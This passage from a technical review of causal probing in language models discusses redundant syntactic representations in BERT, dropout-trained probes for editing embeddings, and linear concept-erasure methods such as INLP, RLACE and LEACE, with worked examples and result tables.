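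This is hard to reconcile with Gong and colleagues' account of dormant backups. They prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in any measurement of that component in the intact model. They therefore compare the effect of deleting each head before and after removing the three main heads. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method identified the eight known backups with a score of 0.94, against 0.67 for the best method that looked only at the intact model. But a head whose effect grows after a deletion need not have been dormant before it, so the result is compatible with both accounts. Ahmad and colleagues' straight lines are better evidence for gradual release than for a switch, at least for the units they tested. They studied one main task and chose most of their candidates because the units' weights were visibly linked to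 words for truth and falsehood.

Ahmad and colleagues reversed signals as well as deleting them, which matters for causal probing. Deletion takes λ from 1 to 0 and changes a later unit's contribution by −γ. Reversal takes λ from 1 to −1 and changes it by −2γ, so the counterweights offset twice as much. Even after a full reversal of the main neurons, the models kept between 43% and 47% of their preference for the correct answer. A researcher who recorded only the models' final answers could easily have called that a null result, but one who recorded probabilities, as Tucker and colleagues did, should have seen a large shift.

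Smaller models may compensate more fully. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) compared six Pythia models on the same name task. When deletions removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution from the heads that retrieve the name, the model with 410 million parameters restored about 0.55 logits, while the one with 12 billion restored about 0.12. BERT-large has around 340 million parameters, so it is close in size to the model that compensated fully. But Pythia predicts text from left to right, and the name task isn't syntactic, so this is only weak evidence about BERT.

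Layers may counteract an edit even when nothing is missing. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The vectors that neighbouring layers add had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where 0 would mean unrelated and −1 exactly opposite. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match. An edit to the output of layer k might therefore affect layer k + 1 in the same way as an unusually large contribution from layer k, and trigger a large correction. The exceptions were GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, and the researchers suggest that these models' use of dropout may be the reason. BERT, which they did not test, also uses dropout, so it may be another exception.

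None of these experiments edited syntax, but they suggest a way to tell compensation from a missed copy. Compensation usually leaves part of the effect in place, and averaging over a few hundred sentences should detect even a third of a real effect. Editing the wrong copy can have no effect at all. So no shift suggests a missed copy more than compensation, while a small shift in the right direction suggests the reverse. The small Pythia model is an exception to this rule.

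Extra copies of the syntactic information and compensation by later layers also call for different remedies. If the probe has missed a copy, or if the model can use either of two, the experimenter needs to edit every copy at once. Later layers would then have no spare copy to use, because they compute everything from the edited embeddings. They might still parse the sentence again from its words and word order, but in an ambiguous sentence these don't settle which tree is right. Compensation is harder to deal with. Researchers who study self-repair often hold later heads at their original outputs to see what the compensation contributed. But a syntactic edit at layer 4 has to pass through later layers to reach the output, so freezing all of them would block the edit's effect along with the compensation.

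### Measuring redundancy in BERT

The two-copy argument needs evidence that real embeddings contain redundant syntax. Tucker and colleagues looked for it in three versions of BERT-base: the original masked-word model, one fine-tuned for question answering, and one fine-tuned for natural language inference (NLI), which means judging whether one sentence follows from another. They took embeddings from the fourth layer, split each into its first and last 384 numbers, and estimated how much information each half carried about a word's depth in the parse tree. If the halves are Z₁ and Z₂, the whole is Z and the depth is D, the test for redundancy is

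I(Z;D) < I(Z₁;D) + I(Z₂;D)

If the halves carried entirely separate information about depth, the whole would carry the sum of the two. If they carried the same information, the whole would carry no more than either half. The estimates, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), were:

| Model | First half | Second half | Whole | Halves added together, minus the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked-word | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
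| Question answering | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| NLI | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

In the question-answering model, the second half alone was as informative as the whole embedding. In the masked-word model, the first half carries 2.2 nats of information on its own but adds only 0.1 nats to what the second half provides.

The last column can understate the overlap, because two halves together sometimes provide information that neither provides alone. For example, the result of one coin flip gives no information about whether two flips match, but you can tell if you know both. This combined information raises the total for the whole, which offsets some of the redundancy. Two halves that pass the test must therefore overlap to some extent, but two that fail may overlap as well.

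Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for 768-dimensional embeddings. Tucker and colleagues used the Mutual Information Neural Estimator, or MINE, which trains a network T to tell real pairs of embeddings and depths from mismatched ones. T gives each pair a score, and training raises the right-hand side of

```
I(Z;D) ≥ (average of T over real pairs) − (average of exp(T) over mismatched pairs)
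```

The right-hand side cannot exceed the true information for any scoring function, so a better network gives a tighter lower bound. Standard deviations across five training runs were below 0.2 nats.

Because the network gives only a lower bound, the embedding can look redundant when it is not. This can happen if the network underestimates the whole embedding, which is the largest input and might be the hardest to learn from. Underestimating the halves doesn't cause this error, since correcting the estimates would only strengthen the case for redundancy.

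The guarantee holds only for averages over all possible pairs. The network trained on 5,000 sentences and could have memorised some of them, which would raise the estimates. The totals do look high, because a variable with 2.8 nats of uncertainty is as unpredictable as a choice among about 16 equally likely values, and most words in newspaper text are fewer than ten links from the root.

The overlap is still probably real. If the masked-word model's two halves carried separate information, the whole would have to carry 4.8 nats, which is equivalent to more than 120 equally likely depths, and parse trees are much shallower than that. Even if every estimate in the table were off by half a nat in the least favourable direction, the two halves would overlap by at least 0.6 nats in each model.

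It is less clear whether this supports the two-copy argument. Tucker and colleagues acknowledge that the split at number 384 is arbitrary. Suppose that BERT recorded depth only once, as a faint pattern across all 768 numbers. Each half would contain part of the pattern, so both halves might predict depth well, and the test would indicate redundancy. Edits based on a probe that relied on the first half would then change that part of the pattern, leaving the model with a weakened signal instead of an untouched copy. The table can't distinguish this case from two separate copies.

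The measurement does not show which part of the embedding the later layers read, if any. It covers only word depth at one layer, while the best-known null result involved tree distance in a larger, 24-layer question-answering model. It makes the two-copy explanation plausible for that result but does not confirm it.

Redundancy in general has broader support. Mueller describes it as very common in pretrained networks, citing *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020) and Tucker and colleagues' measurements. He also notes that engineers can often prune a model, or train a smaller one to imitate it, without losing much performance.

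### Looking for syntax in the other direction

An ordinary probe can rely on one good source of information in an embedding and ignore a second copy. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) reverse the task. Their encoding probe starts from known features of a word and tries to predict every number in its embedding, including those that hold any second copy.

For BERT-base, they described each word with two sets of features. The lexical set was a standard vector for the word, the same in every context. The syntactic set included its part of speech, its grammatical relation and its depth in the parse tree. They fitted a linear regression from these features to the embeddings at each layer and measured the unexplained variance, the share of the variation in the embeddings that the regression failed to predict. Then they refitted the regression without one of the sets and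 measured how much the unexplained variance rose.

Removing either the lexical or the syntactic features made BERT's embeddings harder to predict at every layer, and removing the lexical features had the larger effect. So the syntactic features explain something about the embeddings that word identity does not. It is uncertain how much of this is parse structure, because the syntactic set also included the word's position in the sentence and the sentence's length. BERT receives each word's position as input, so position alone could explain some of the syntactic features' effect.

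Shen and colleagues also found that a property can be easy to decode while making up very little of an embedding. In a speech model fine-tuned to recognise speakers, an ordinary probe could identify speech sounds from the top layers with better-than-baseline accuracy, but removing the phonetic features from the encoding probe made almost no difference in those layers. The ordinary probe had presumably found a faint trace of the sounds, and editing the embedding with such a probe would change little more than that trace.

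The earlier two-number example shows why the direction matters for editing. The ordinary probe weighted the copies 1 to 100, so its edit left copy 1 almost untouched. An encoding probe would predict each copy from s and learn that both equal s on average. Using that probe to switch the parse would change both numbers by the same amount, from (1, 1) to (−1, −1). This edit would affect a model that reads either copy.

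Shen and colleagues did not edit any embeddings, and they stress that their method is observational, so it can't show which part of an embedding the model uses. An edit based on an encoding probe would change everything that tends to vary with the parse, including information about meaning or word position that the features don't capture, so a shift in the output might have nothing to do with syntax.

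## Training the probe with dropout

In their 2022 study, Tucker and colleagues hid random parts of the embedding while training a probe, so that it could not rely on one copy of the parse. They used these dropout probes to re-examine the 2021 conclusion that a question-answering BERT does not use syntax.

### One probe in place of many

The idea starts with many probes, each given a different fixed subset of the numbers in an embedding. In the two-copy example, a probe given only copy 1 has to use that copy, however noisy it is. With enough subsets, every number that carries information about the parse becomes necessary to some probe.

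Training such a collection for every layer would be slow. Tucker and colleagues approximated it with one probe whose first layer applies dropout:

1. For each training batch, set a random share α of the embedding's numbers to zero.
2. Predict word depths or tree distances from what is left, and adjust the probe's weights to reduce the error.
3. Draw a new random mask for the next batch.
4. After training, switch dropout off, freeze the weights, and edit embeddings through the probe as in the basic test.

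The same weights have to work under every mask, so the probe can't depend on any single number in the embedding. Leaving dropout on during step 4 would block the gradient to a different part of the embedding at each update. It would also make the probe's loss fluctuate, so the experimenter could not easily tell when the edit had reached its target.

The design was otherwise conventional, with each probe having 768 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,024 units and an output layer. For the question-answering model, the researchers tried dropout rates from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. A rate of 0 gives an ordinary probe, which serves as the baseline. They trained separate depth and distance probes for every layer and dropout rate, using five random seeds for each. One probe took about two minutes to train on a desktop graphics card, so a full grid of 1,200 probes for a 12-layer model would take about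 40 hours.

Tucker and colleagues reasoned that a probe that uses every informative number must also use the ones the model uses, so an edit through the probe will reach the model's copy. But the edit will change that copy enough only if dropout makes the probe's weights much more even than they were in the earlier example. The ordinary probe there gave copy 1 a weight of 1 and copy 2 a weight of 100, so its edit barely changed copy 1.

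### How dropout changes the weights

For a linear probe trained on squared error, a short calculation shows how far it does so. Let wᵢ be the probe's weight on the number zᵢ. Each number survives the mask with probability 1 − α, so on average it contributes (1 − α)wᵢzᵢ to the reading. Call vᵢ = (1 − α)wᵢ the effective weight. The reading also varies from mask to mask, and its variance is α/(1 − α) times the sum of the vᵢ²zᵢ². The expected squared error is the squared error of the average reading plus this variance:

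```
expected loss = E[(s − Σ vᵢzᵢ)²] + (α / (1 − α)) · Σ vᵢ² · E[zᵢ²]
```

The first term is the loss of an ordinary probe, and the second is a penalty on large weights. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues derived the same penalty for linear regression in *Dropout* (2014), the paper that introduced the method.

Because the penalty squares the weights, spreading a given total weight across several inputs gives a smaller penalty than putting it all on one. If two inputs are identical, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 produce the same output as weights of 1 and 0, but with half the penalty.

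In the two-copy example, copy 1 is s plus noise with variance 1, so its mean square is 2. Copy 2 has noise with variance 0.01 and a mean square of 1.01. Minimising the expected loss gives

```
v₁ : v₂ = (1.01/(1 − α) − 1) : (2/(1 − α) − 1)
```

The table shows how the embedding (1, 1) changes under the smallest edit that reverses the probe's reading. The readings are rescaled to be 1 before the edit and −1 after it.

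| Dropout rate α | Weights, copy 1 : copy 2 | (1, 1) becomes | Noise variance of the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 100 | (0.98, −1.02) | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 1 : 10 | (0.78, −1.18) | 0.017 |
| 0.4 | 1 : 3.4 | (0.30, −1.38) | 0.057 |
| 0.9 | 1 : 2.1 | (−0.15, −1.41) | 0.109 |

At a dropout rate of 0.4, the edit moves copy 1 about 35 times as far as it does without dropout. If the later layers read only copy 1, their input has now moved about a third of the way to the value for the other parse, which should clearly change the output probabilities. The model's top answer might not change, though, because copy 1 is still positive and becomes negative only when the dropout rate exceeds about 0.69.

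No dropout rate makes the two weights equal. As α approaches 1, their ratio levels off at about 1:2, and copy 1 never falls below about −0.21. At these rates the probe rarely receives both copies in the same batch, so each weight settles where it would if that copy were the only input, and the noisier copy still gets the smaller weight. Dropout therefore spreads the edit across both copies unevenly, whereas the encoding-probe edit described earlier would take (1, 1) to (−1, −1).

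As the last column shows, copy 2 alone predicts the parse very well, and moving any weight to copy 1 makes the prediction noisier.

### Would a simpler penalty do the same?

The dropout penalty closely resembles the penalty in ridge regression, a much older method that adds μ · Σvᵢ² to the loss, where μ sets the penalty's strength. The formulas differ only in that dropout multiplies each squared weight by the mean square of its input.

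Ridge does better than dropout in the two-copy example. Its weights are in the ratio (0.01 + μ) : (1 + μ). At μ = 1 this is about 1 : 2, the most even ratio dropout can reach. As μ grows, the ratio approaches 1 : 1 and the edit approaches (−1, −1). Ridge's weakness is that, unlike dropout, it depends on the units, so multiplying copy 1 by ten would change how a ridge probe divides its reliance between the copies.

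Tucker and colleagues did not test a ridge penalty, an ordinary penalty on large weights that might have worked as well. Their experiments can therefore show that dropout changes the result, but not that the random masking is essential.

The similarity also helps if each copy is a pattern across hundreds of numbers, which is more likely than a copy stored in a single number. Dropout hides individual numbers, so every mask would leave part of every such copy visible. But if all the numbers in the embedding have the same mean square c, the dropout penalty is exactly a ridge penalty with μ = cα/(1 − α), and ridge works on patterns as well as on single numbers. How well it works depends on c. If the two copies are separate patterns of unit length and α is 0.4, the ratio of their weights is about 1 : 2 with c = 1.5, but a much less even 1 : 14 or so with c = 0.1.

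All this is exact only for the average loss of a linear probe. Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber (2024) proved in *Dropout Regularization Versus ℓ2-Penalization in the Linear Model* that even in linear regression, gradient descent with dropout and a fixed learning rate does not settle exactly on the solution that the penalty implies. Some randomness always remains, although averaging the weights over the training steps removes the gap. The probes in the BERT experiments also had hidden layers, and Srivastava and colleagues note that a formula for the penalty is hard to obtain for such networks. The example is therefore a guide to the direction of the effect in BERT but gives little information about its size.

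### Choosing the dropout rate and the loss target

The experimenter has to choose a dropout rate and decide when to stop editing. In 2021, the edits continued until the probe's loss stopped improving. In 2022, Tucker and colleagues stopped each edit when the probe's loss reached a set target. They tried targets from 0.3, for a weak edit, down to 0.05, for a strong one.

Lower targets generally produced larger changes in the model's output, and so did higher dropout rates, up to a point. The results were similar over a wide range of positive rates. Many of the paper's main plots use a rate of 0.4, which is higher than usual for an input layer. Srivastava and colleagues suggest hiding about 20% of real-valued inputs, but they were trying to make networks more accurate, while dropout makes a probe somewhat less accurate so that the edit is broader.

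The two settings interact, because the dropout penalty shrinks the probe's readings. Without the rescaling used in the table, the example probe gives (1, 1) a reading of 0.99 when α is 0, 0.65 when α is 0.4, and only 0.14 when α is 0.9. If the experimenter edits until the reading is exactly −1, which means a loss of zero, the results are:

| Dropout rate α | (1, 1) becomes | Length of the edit |
|---|---|---|
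| 0 | (0.98, −1.03) | 2.0 |
| 0.4 | (0.12, −2.01) | 3.1 |
| 0.9 | (−3.70, −8.81) | 10.9 |

The last edit puts both numbers far outside their normal range. A real probe's readings should shrink less, because it has 768 inputs and the effects of the mask partly average out. Still, reaching the same loss target can take a longer edit with a dropout probe than with an ordinary one. Anyone who compares dropout rates should record how far each edit moves the embeddings, and probably use milder targets at higher rates.

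In their work on GPT-2, Eisape and colleagues dealt with the loss of accuracy by training one set of probes without dropout to measure how well parser moves could be decoded, and another with a dropout rate of 0.4 to make the edits. This seems a sensible default, since a probe that works well for editing need not be the most accurate at decoding.

### Depth edits begin to work in the masked-word model

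Tucker and colleagues first tested the original BERT-base on masked words, using 243 Coordination sentences and 150 NP/Z sentences. The most interesting change was in the depth probes. Without dropout, edits made with these probes had little or no effect on the Coordination sentences. With a dropout rate of 0.4, edits towards the plural parse raised the probability of words such as "were", and edits towards the singular parse lowered it.

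The researchers also averaged, across layers, the difference between the outputs after the two edits. For any given loss target, this average was generally larger at higher dropout rates, for both kinds of probe and both sets of sentences. Depth probes still had smaller effects than distance probes. Edits to the earlier layers usually had the largest effects, so the average understates how large the effect can be at a well-chosen layer.

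This undermines the 2021 suggestion that BERT relies on tree distances and not depths, at least for BERT-base. Tucker and colleagues conclude that BERT also uses a depth-based representation. The experiment is weaker evidence for that conclusion, because depths and distances are closely related. In the telescope sentence, moving "with" from "saw" to "boy" increases the depth of "with", "telescope" and the last "the" by one, and also changes 15 distances. A depth probe trained with dropout will put some weight on anything that helps to predict depth, including numbers that encode distance. Edits made with the probe might work by changing those numbers, even if the model does not represent depth separately.

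### The question-answering model responds too

The next model was a BERT-base fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0, a later version of the reading-comprehension dataset. Tucker and colleagues tested it on relative-clause and telescope-type (NP/VP) sentences like those used in 2021, and added a question-answering version of the Coordination suite. One prompt in that suite is "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" The answer starts at "the men" if the speaker saw that both groups were tall, and at "the women" if the speaker saw the men and, separately, the women were tall.

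The probes had learned to parse single sentences, but this model takes a passage and a question together. The researchers therefore edited only the embeddings of the ambiguous sentence and left the question's embeddings unchanged.

On the Coordination prompts, ordinary depth probes gave noisy results and ordinary distance probes had a small effect. Dropout probes had much larger effects, and these varied less between layers and between training runs. At layer 2, for example, ordinary distance probes shifted the model's predictions by at most 2% between the two parses, while probes with a dropout rate of 0.5 shifted them by roughly 20%. (A caption in the paper attributes these results to the Coordination suite, although the accompanying text calls it the "attachment" suite.)

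Effects were smaller for relative clauses and telescope-type sentences. Tucker and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a weaker link between syntax and its answers for these constructions. In all three suites, depth probes trained with dropout still gave larger effects than those trained without it, at every rate they tried.

Dropout made the probes worse at parsing, so better parsing does not explain the improvement. The distance probes' predictions correlated less well with true tree distances, and the depth probes identified the root of the sentence less often. This fits the two-copy example, in which the reading gets noisier as the weights become more even. It is also a reason not to choose a probe for editing by its accuracy, since that would favour the probes that missed the effect.

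Accuracy still matters to some extent. Tucker and colleagues trained their probes for up to 100 passes through the data, while earlier work had stopped at 30. When they trained the ordinary distance probe for only 30 passes, its small effect on the question-answering model shrank further.

### Injecting the correct parse

If the question-answering model uses syntax, then giving it a better parse should improve its answers. Tucker and colleagues tested this on 288 prompts such as:

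- "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?"
- "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which were green. What was green?"

The verb makes these sentences unambiguous by showing that the cabinet is green in the first and the keys are green in the second. The researchers edited the model's embeddings towards the correct parse and compared its answers with and without the edit.

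This is a harder test than shifting the model's interpretation of an ambiguous sentence, because damage to the embeddings would normally make the answers worse. The prompts also include both versions of the verb, so an edit that just pushed the model towards the first noun would improve the answers for one version and worsen them for the other.

The researchers tried editing layers 1 to 7 on a separate validation set with different words, and chose layer 4. The table below shows the scores at that layer. Each cell lists F1, which gives partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the correct one, and then the percentage of answers that matched exactly.

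| Probe loss target | No dropout | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (strongest edit) | 71.9 / 62.5 | 75.8 / 64.1 | 74.2 / 65.6 | 67.2 / 59.4 |
| 0.1 | 72.6 / 60.4 | 72.7 / 60.9 | 75.0 / 65.6 | 71.9 / 64.1 |
| 0.2 | 71.9 / 59.4 | 72.7 / 60.9 | 75.8 / 65.6 | 75.0 / 65.6 |
| 0.3 (weakest edit) | 73.4 / 60.9 | 72.7 / 60.9 | 75.0 / 64.1 | 75.8 / 65.6 |

The best validation scores were slightly higher with dropout (75.8 for F1 and 65.6 for exact matches) than without it (73.4 and 62.5). Nearly all the exact-match scores are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the validation set had only 64 prompts. If so, the best exact-match scores with and without dropout differ by two prompts. The validation scores don't include the unedited model, so we can't tell from them how much any of these edits helped.

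The main test, on the 288 prompts, gives better evidence. Edits through dropout probes improved the model's F1 over a range of dropout rates and loss targets, and higher dropout rates typically helped more. But performance got worse when the highest rates were combined with the strongest edits. Tucker and colleagues suspect that these edits produced embeddings unlike any the model normally processes.

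The validation scores are also consistent with the same loss target producing longer edits at higher dropout rates, though 64 prompts are too few to establish this. Among the dropout probes, the loss target with the best F1 becomes milder as the dropout rate rises, from 0.05 at a rate of 0.1 to 0.3 at a rate of 0.3. With the strongest edits, a dropout rate of 0.3 gave a lower F1 than no dropout at five of the seven layers.

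The method is not yet a practical way to improve a question-answering system, because the researchers knew the correct parse from the template that generated each sentence. On ordinary text, a separate parser would have to supply the parse, and its mistakes would also go into the embeddings. The result is still valuable evidence about the model, because the later layers could turn a better parse into better answers. That would be surprising if they made no use of syntax.

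### Does redundancy explain the 2021 null result?

It would be easy to read these results as showing that the 2021 null result was a false negative caused by redundant copies. They make that more likely, but the two experiments differed in several other ways:

| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Question-answering model | BERT-large, 24 layers | BERT-base, 12 layers |
| Constructions | Relative clause, NP/VP | Relative clause, NP/VP, Coordination |
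| Probe training | Up to 30 passes through the data | Up to 100 passes |
| End of the edit | Probe loss stops improving | Probe loss reaches a set target |

Tucker and colleagues did not run dropout probes on the model that had given the null result. Their clearest results also came from Coordination, which they had not tried on a question-answering model in 2021. The two constructions used in both experiments gave weaker effects in 2022. The larger model may use syntax less in those constructions, or the shorter training of the 2021 probes may have hidden an effect that was already small.

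The comparison within the 2022 experiment is better controlled, since the ordinary and dropout probes used the same model and prompts and had the same training limit. But the ordinary distance probes already produced a small effect on Coordination, so dropout mostly made that effect larger and steadier, rather than turning a complete null result into a positive one.

Even this comparison doesn't control for the length of the edit. The researchers matched the edits on probe loss, and a dropout probe may need a longer edit to reach the same loss. The results for different loss targets suggest that longer edits have larger effects, so some of the apparent benefit of dropout could come from the extra length. The difference in length hardly matters in the two-copy example. The edit in the first table has a length of 2.5 when α is 0.4, and an edit of that length through the ordinary probe would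 move copy 1 by only 0.025, compared with 0.70 through the dropout probe. A simple check in BERT would be to move the embeddings by the same distance with each probe and compare the outputs.

Tucker and colleagues also did not include random edits of the same length as a control. This omission is less serious because they always compared edits towards two different parses, and random damage should affect both alike. Random damage is an even less likely explanation for the improvement on the injection test.

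A random control would also fail to catch a subtler problem. A dropout probe spreads its weight over everything that helps to predict the parse, and some of that may not be syntax. Suppose that the embedding in the two-copy example has a third number, which encodes some aspect of meaning. In newspaper text it happens to be slightly higher for one parse than for the other, so that

```
number 3 = 0.5 · s + noise with variance 1
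```

An ordinary probe gives such a weak clue only 1/200 of the weight of copy 2. With a dropout rate of 0.4, this fraction rises to about 1/5. Reversing the parse now moves the third number from 0.5 to about 0.04, almost halfway to its usual value for the other parse. If the later layers use this number, the output could shift in the predicted direction even though the model doesn't use either copy of the parse. Dropout therefore makes false negatives less likely but this kind of false positive more likely. Canby and colleagues found a similar trade-off between changing the target property fully and leaving other properties alone in all the editing methods they tested.

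The injection test limits how much this can explain, because information that only loosely accompanies the parse should be little help in determining whether the keys or the cabinet are green. The same researchers found almost no change in the output of two models fine-tuned for natural language inference, so dropout probes don't change every model's output. On balance, the 2022 experiments give good evidence that the question-answering model uses syntax in Coordination sentences and in sentences like those about the keys and the cabinet. They give weaker evidence about why the larger model did not respond in 2021.

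### Later use of dropout probes

The closest thing to a replication is the GPT-2 study by Eisape and colleagues, published later in 2022. They report that training probes with a high dropout rate improved their edits, but they don't give figures for the same edits without dropout. Even with dropout, two of their three probe designs failed to shift the model's continuations as expected. The study was not an independent check, since two of its four authors, Eisape and Levy, had worked on the BERT study.

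No replication on a newer model appears to have been published as of December 2026, and work on current models has mostly taken other approaches. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, compared editing methods on Llama 3 8B and Pythia-70M but did not include a dropout probe. They raise much the same concern as the 2022 study, that a probe may separate the values of a property along a different boundary from the one the model uses, but they address it by editing without a probe. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) relies mainly on causal methods that need no training, partly because trained ones can overfit.

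The direct evidence for dropout probes comes from BERT-base and two sizes of GPT-2, models released in 2018 and 2019. The reasoning behind the probes applies to any model that stores the same information more than once. But the best dropout rate and loss target will depend on how a model stores that information, and there is no reason to assume 0.4 suits a model with embeddings several times as long.

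## Removing every linear trace of a property

In the two-copy example, dropout made the probe use both copies of the parse, but the edit still changed them unevenly. A more thorough approach is to delete the property from the embeddings. Researchers find a direction from which a linear probe can predict the property, remove that direction, and train a new probe on what is left, repeating until no linear probe can predict the property. An embedding with no parse favors neither "was" nor "were", so researchers usually measure whether the model gets worse at a task instead.

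### Deleting one direction at a time

The best-known algorithm for this is iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed to strip gender from word vectors. For a property with two values it works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property. Its weights form a vector θ.
2. Multiply every embedding by P = I − θθᵀ/||θ||². This deletes the part of the embedding that lies along θ, so the probe now gives every word the same reading.
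3. Train a new probe on the projected embeddings and repeat step 2 with its weights.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the commonest value.

Each new probe is at right angles to all the earlier ones, so each round removes one dimension from the embeddings. If the property has k values, the probe has k weight vectors, and a round can remove up to k dimensions.

In the two-copy example, the first probe weights copy 2 a hundred times as heavily as copy 1. Deleting that direction turns (1, 1) into (0.99, −0.01) and (−1, −1) into (−0.99, 0.01). Copy 2 is almost gone, but copy 1 is nearly unchanged, so the output of a model that reads copy 1 would barely change. The second probe can no longer rely on copy 2, so it learns to read copy 1 and gets the parse right 84% of the time. The second round then deletes this probe's direction too.

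That leaves nothing, because the embedding had only two dimensions. Real embeddings have more, but INLP removes many of them. Ravfogel and colleagues ran it for 300 rounds to remove gender from BERT's 768-dimensional embeddings of short biographies. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted each person's profession from the embeddings fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

### One direction can be enough

INLP deletes more than it has to because it removes the direction that best predicts the property, rather than the direction in which the average embeddings differ. In the two-copy example, the average embeddings for the two parses are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so they differ along (1, 1). If we delete that direction, all that remains is copy 1 minus copy 2, which is only noise because the parse cancels out.

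Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, find such directions by setting up a contest. A linear probe adjusts its weights θ to reduce its error, while an opponent chooses a projection P that deletes k directions and makes the error as large as possible:

```
minimise over θ, maximise over P:   Σ over examples   loss(property, θᵀPx)
```

When the probe is an ordinary linear regression, the opponent does best by deleting the direction of covariance between the embeddings and the property, which is (1, 1) in the example. Classification has no such formula, so their method, RLACE, alternates small steps for the probe and the opponent. On BERT's embeddings of biographies, deleting one direction with RLACE cut a probe's accuracy on gender from 99.3% to 52.5%, slightly below the 53.5% it could get by always guessing the more common gender. Accuracy on professions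 barely changed, from 79.1% to 78.9%. Deleting INLP's first direction left gender accuracy at 99.0%. Deleting 100 directions with INLP lowered it to 53.2%, but accuracy on professions fell to 71.9%.

Mean projection directly removes the difference between the classes' average embeddings. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one such projection hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

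*LEACE* (2023) explains why averages are enough. The paper proves that a linear probe can't improve on a constant guess, under any convex training loss, exactly when every value of the property has the same average embedding. (Cross-entropy and squared error are both convex.) It then derives the smallest linear edit that achieves this:

```
r(x) = x − W⁺ Q W (x − μ)
```

Here μ is the average embedding, W rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction, Q picks out the directions that still vary with the property, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. In the two-copy example the formula reduces to

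```
reading     = (copy 1 + 100 · copy 2) / 101
new copy 1  = copy 1 − reading
new copy 2  = copy 2 − reading
```

So LEACE reads the parse with the same weights as the ordinary probe, but subtracts the reading equally from both copies. The table compares the methods on this example:

| Method | Directions deleted | Mean squared change to the embedding | Accuracy of a new linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
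| INLP, one round | 1 | 1.0 | 84% |
| INLP, two rounds | 2 | 3.0 | 50% |
| Mean projection | 1 | 2.5 | 50% |
| LEACE | 1 | 2.0 | 50% |

The guarantee doesn't rule out every linear rule for recovering the property. Suppose one number in an embedding is always 0 for singular words, while for plural words it is −1 two-thirds of the time and 2 otherwise. Both averages are 0, so a linear probe trained with cross-entropy learns nothing. But if singular and plural words are equally common, the rule "below −0.5 means plural" is right five times out of six, and a single unit in a neural network can apply such a threshold. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also notes that a linear score can still be useful for ranking one example above another when the averages are equal.

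### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to test which linguistic properties BERT needs to predict words. They deleted a property from BERT-base's final embeddings, passed the result to the layer that outputs words, and counted correct predictions. As a control, they deleted as many random directions as INLP had removed.

The main experiment left the words visible in the input, so BERT only had to reproduce them, and unedited it was right 94% of the time. The results, in percent, were:

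| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before deletion | Words correct after deletion | Words correct after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label (subject, object and so on) | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity (person, place and so on) | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
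| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Elazar and colleagues concluded that BERT uses the first four properties but not phrase boundaries, at least at this point in the network. They also found no correlation between a probe's accuracy on a property and the damage from deleting it. In the clearest case, a probe beat guessing by about 25 points on phrase boundaries, but deleting them did no harm.

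The lack of correlation is less convincing as a general result, because it rests on only six properties and raw accuracy is a poor measure of how decodable they are. Always guessing the most common label scores 86% on named entities but only 11% on dependency labels. If we subtract these guessing scores from the probe accuracies, the rank correlation with the damage rises from about zero to 0.77. That figure is also unreliable, because the properties with more labels also had more directions removed.

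The result for dependency labels is harder to interpret, because deleting 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions ruins the model whichever dimensions are deleted. Deleting the same number at random left accuracy only five points higher. As a second check, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model as extra input and retrained its output layer. This brought accuracy to 97.3% for the 12 part-of-speech tags but only to 73.8% for dependency labels, so INLP had removed other information along with the dependency labels.

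Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that removing a property can damage other information even under ideal conditions. Suppose one set of numbers in the embedding encodes the property perfectly, and another set encodes something the main task needs. If the two are correlated in the examples that are hardest for the probe to separate, a probe trained to leave the widest margin between the property's values will put some weight on both sets. Deleting the probe's direction then damages the second set. Performance on the main task drops even if the model never used the property, which would be a false positive for amnesic probing.

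Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties with more precise methods. The table gives the percentage of words that BERT got right, with the matching random control in brackets:

| Method | Dependency label | Part of speech, 45 tags | Part of speech, 12 tags |
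|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

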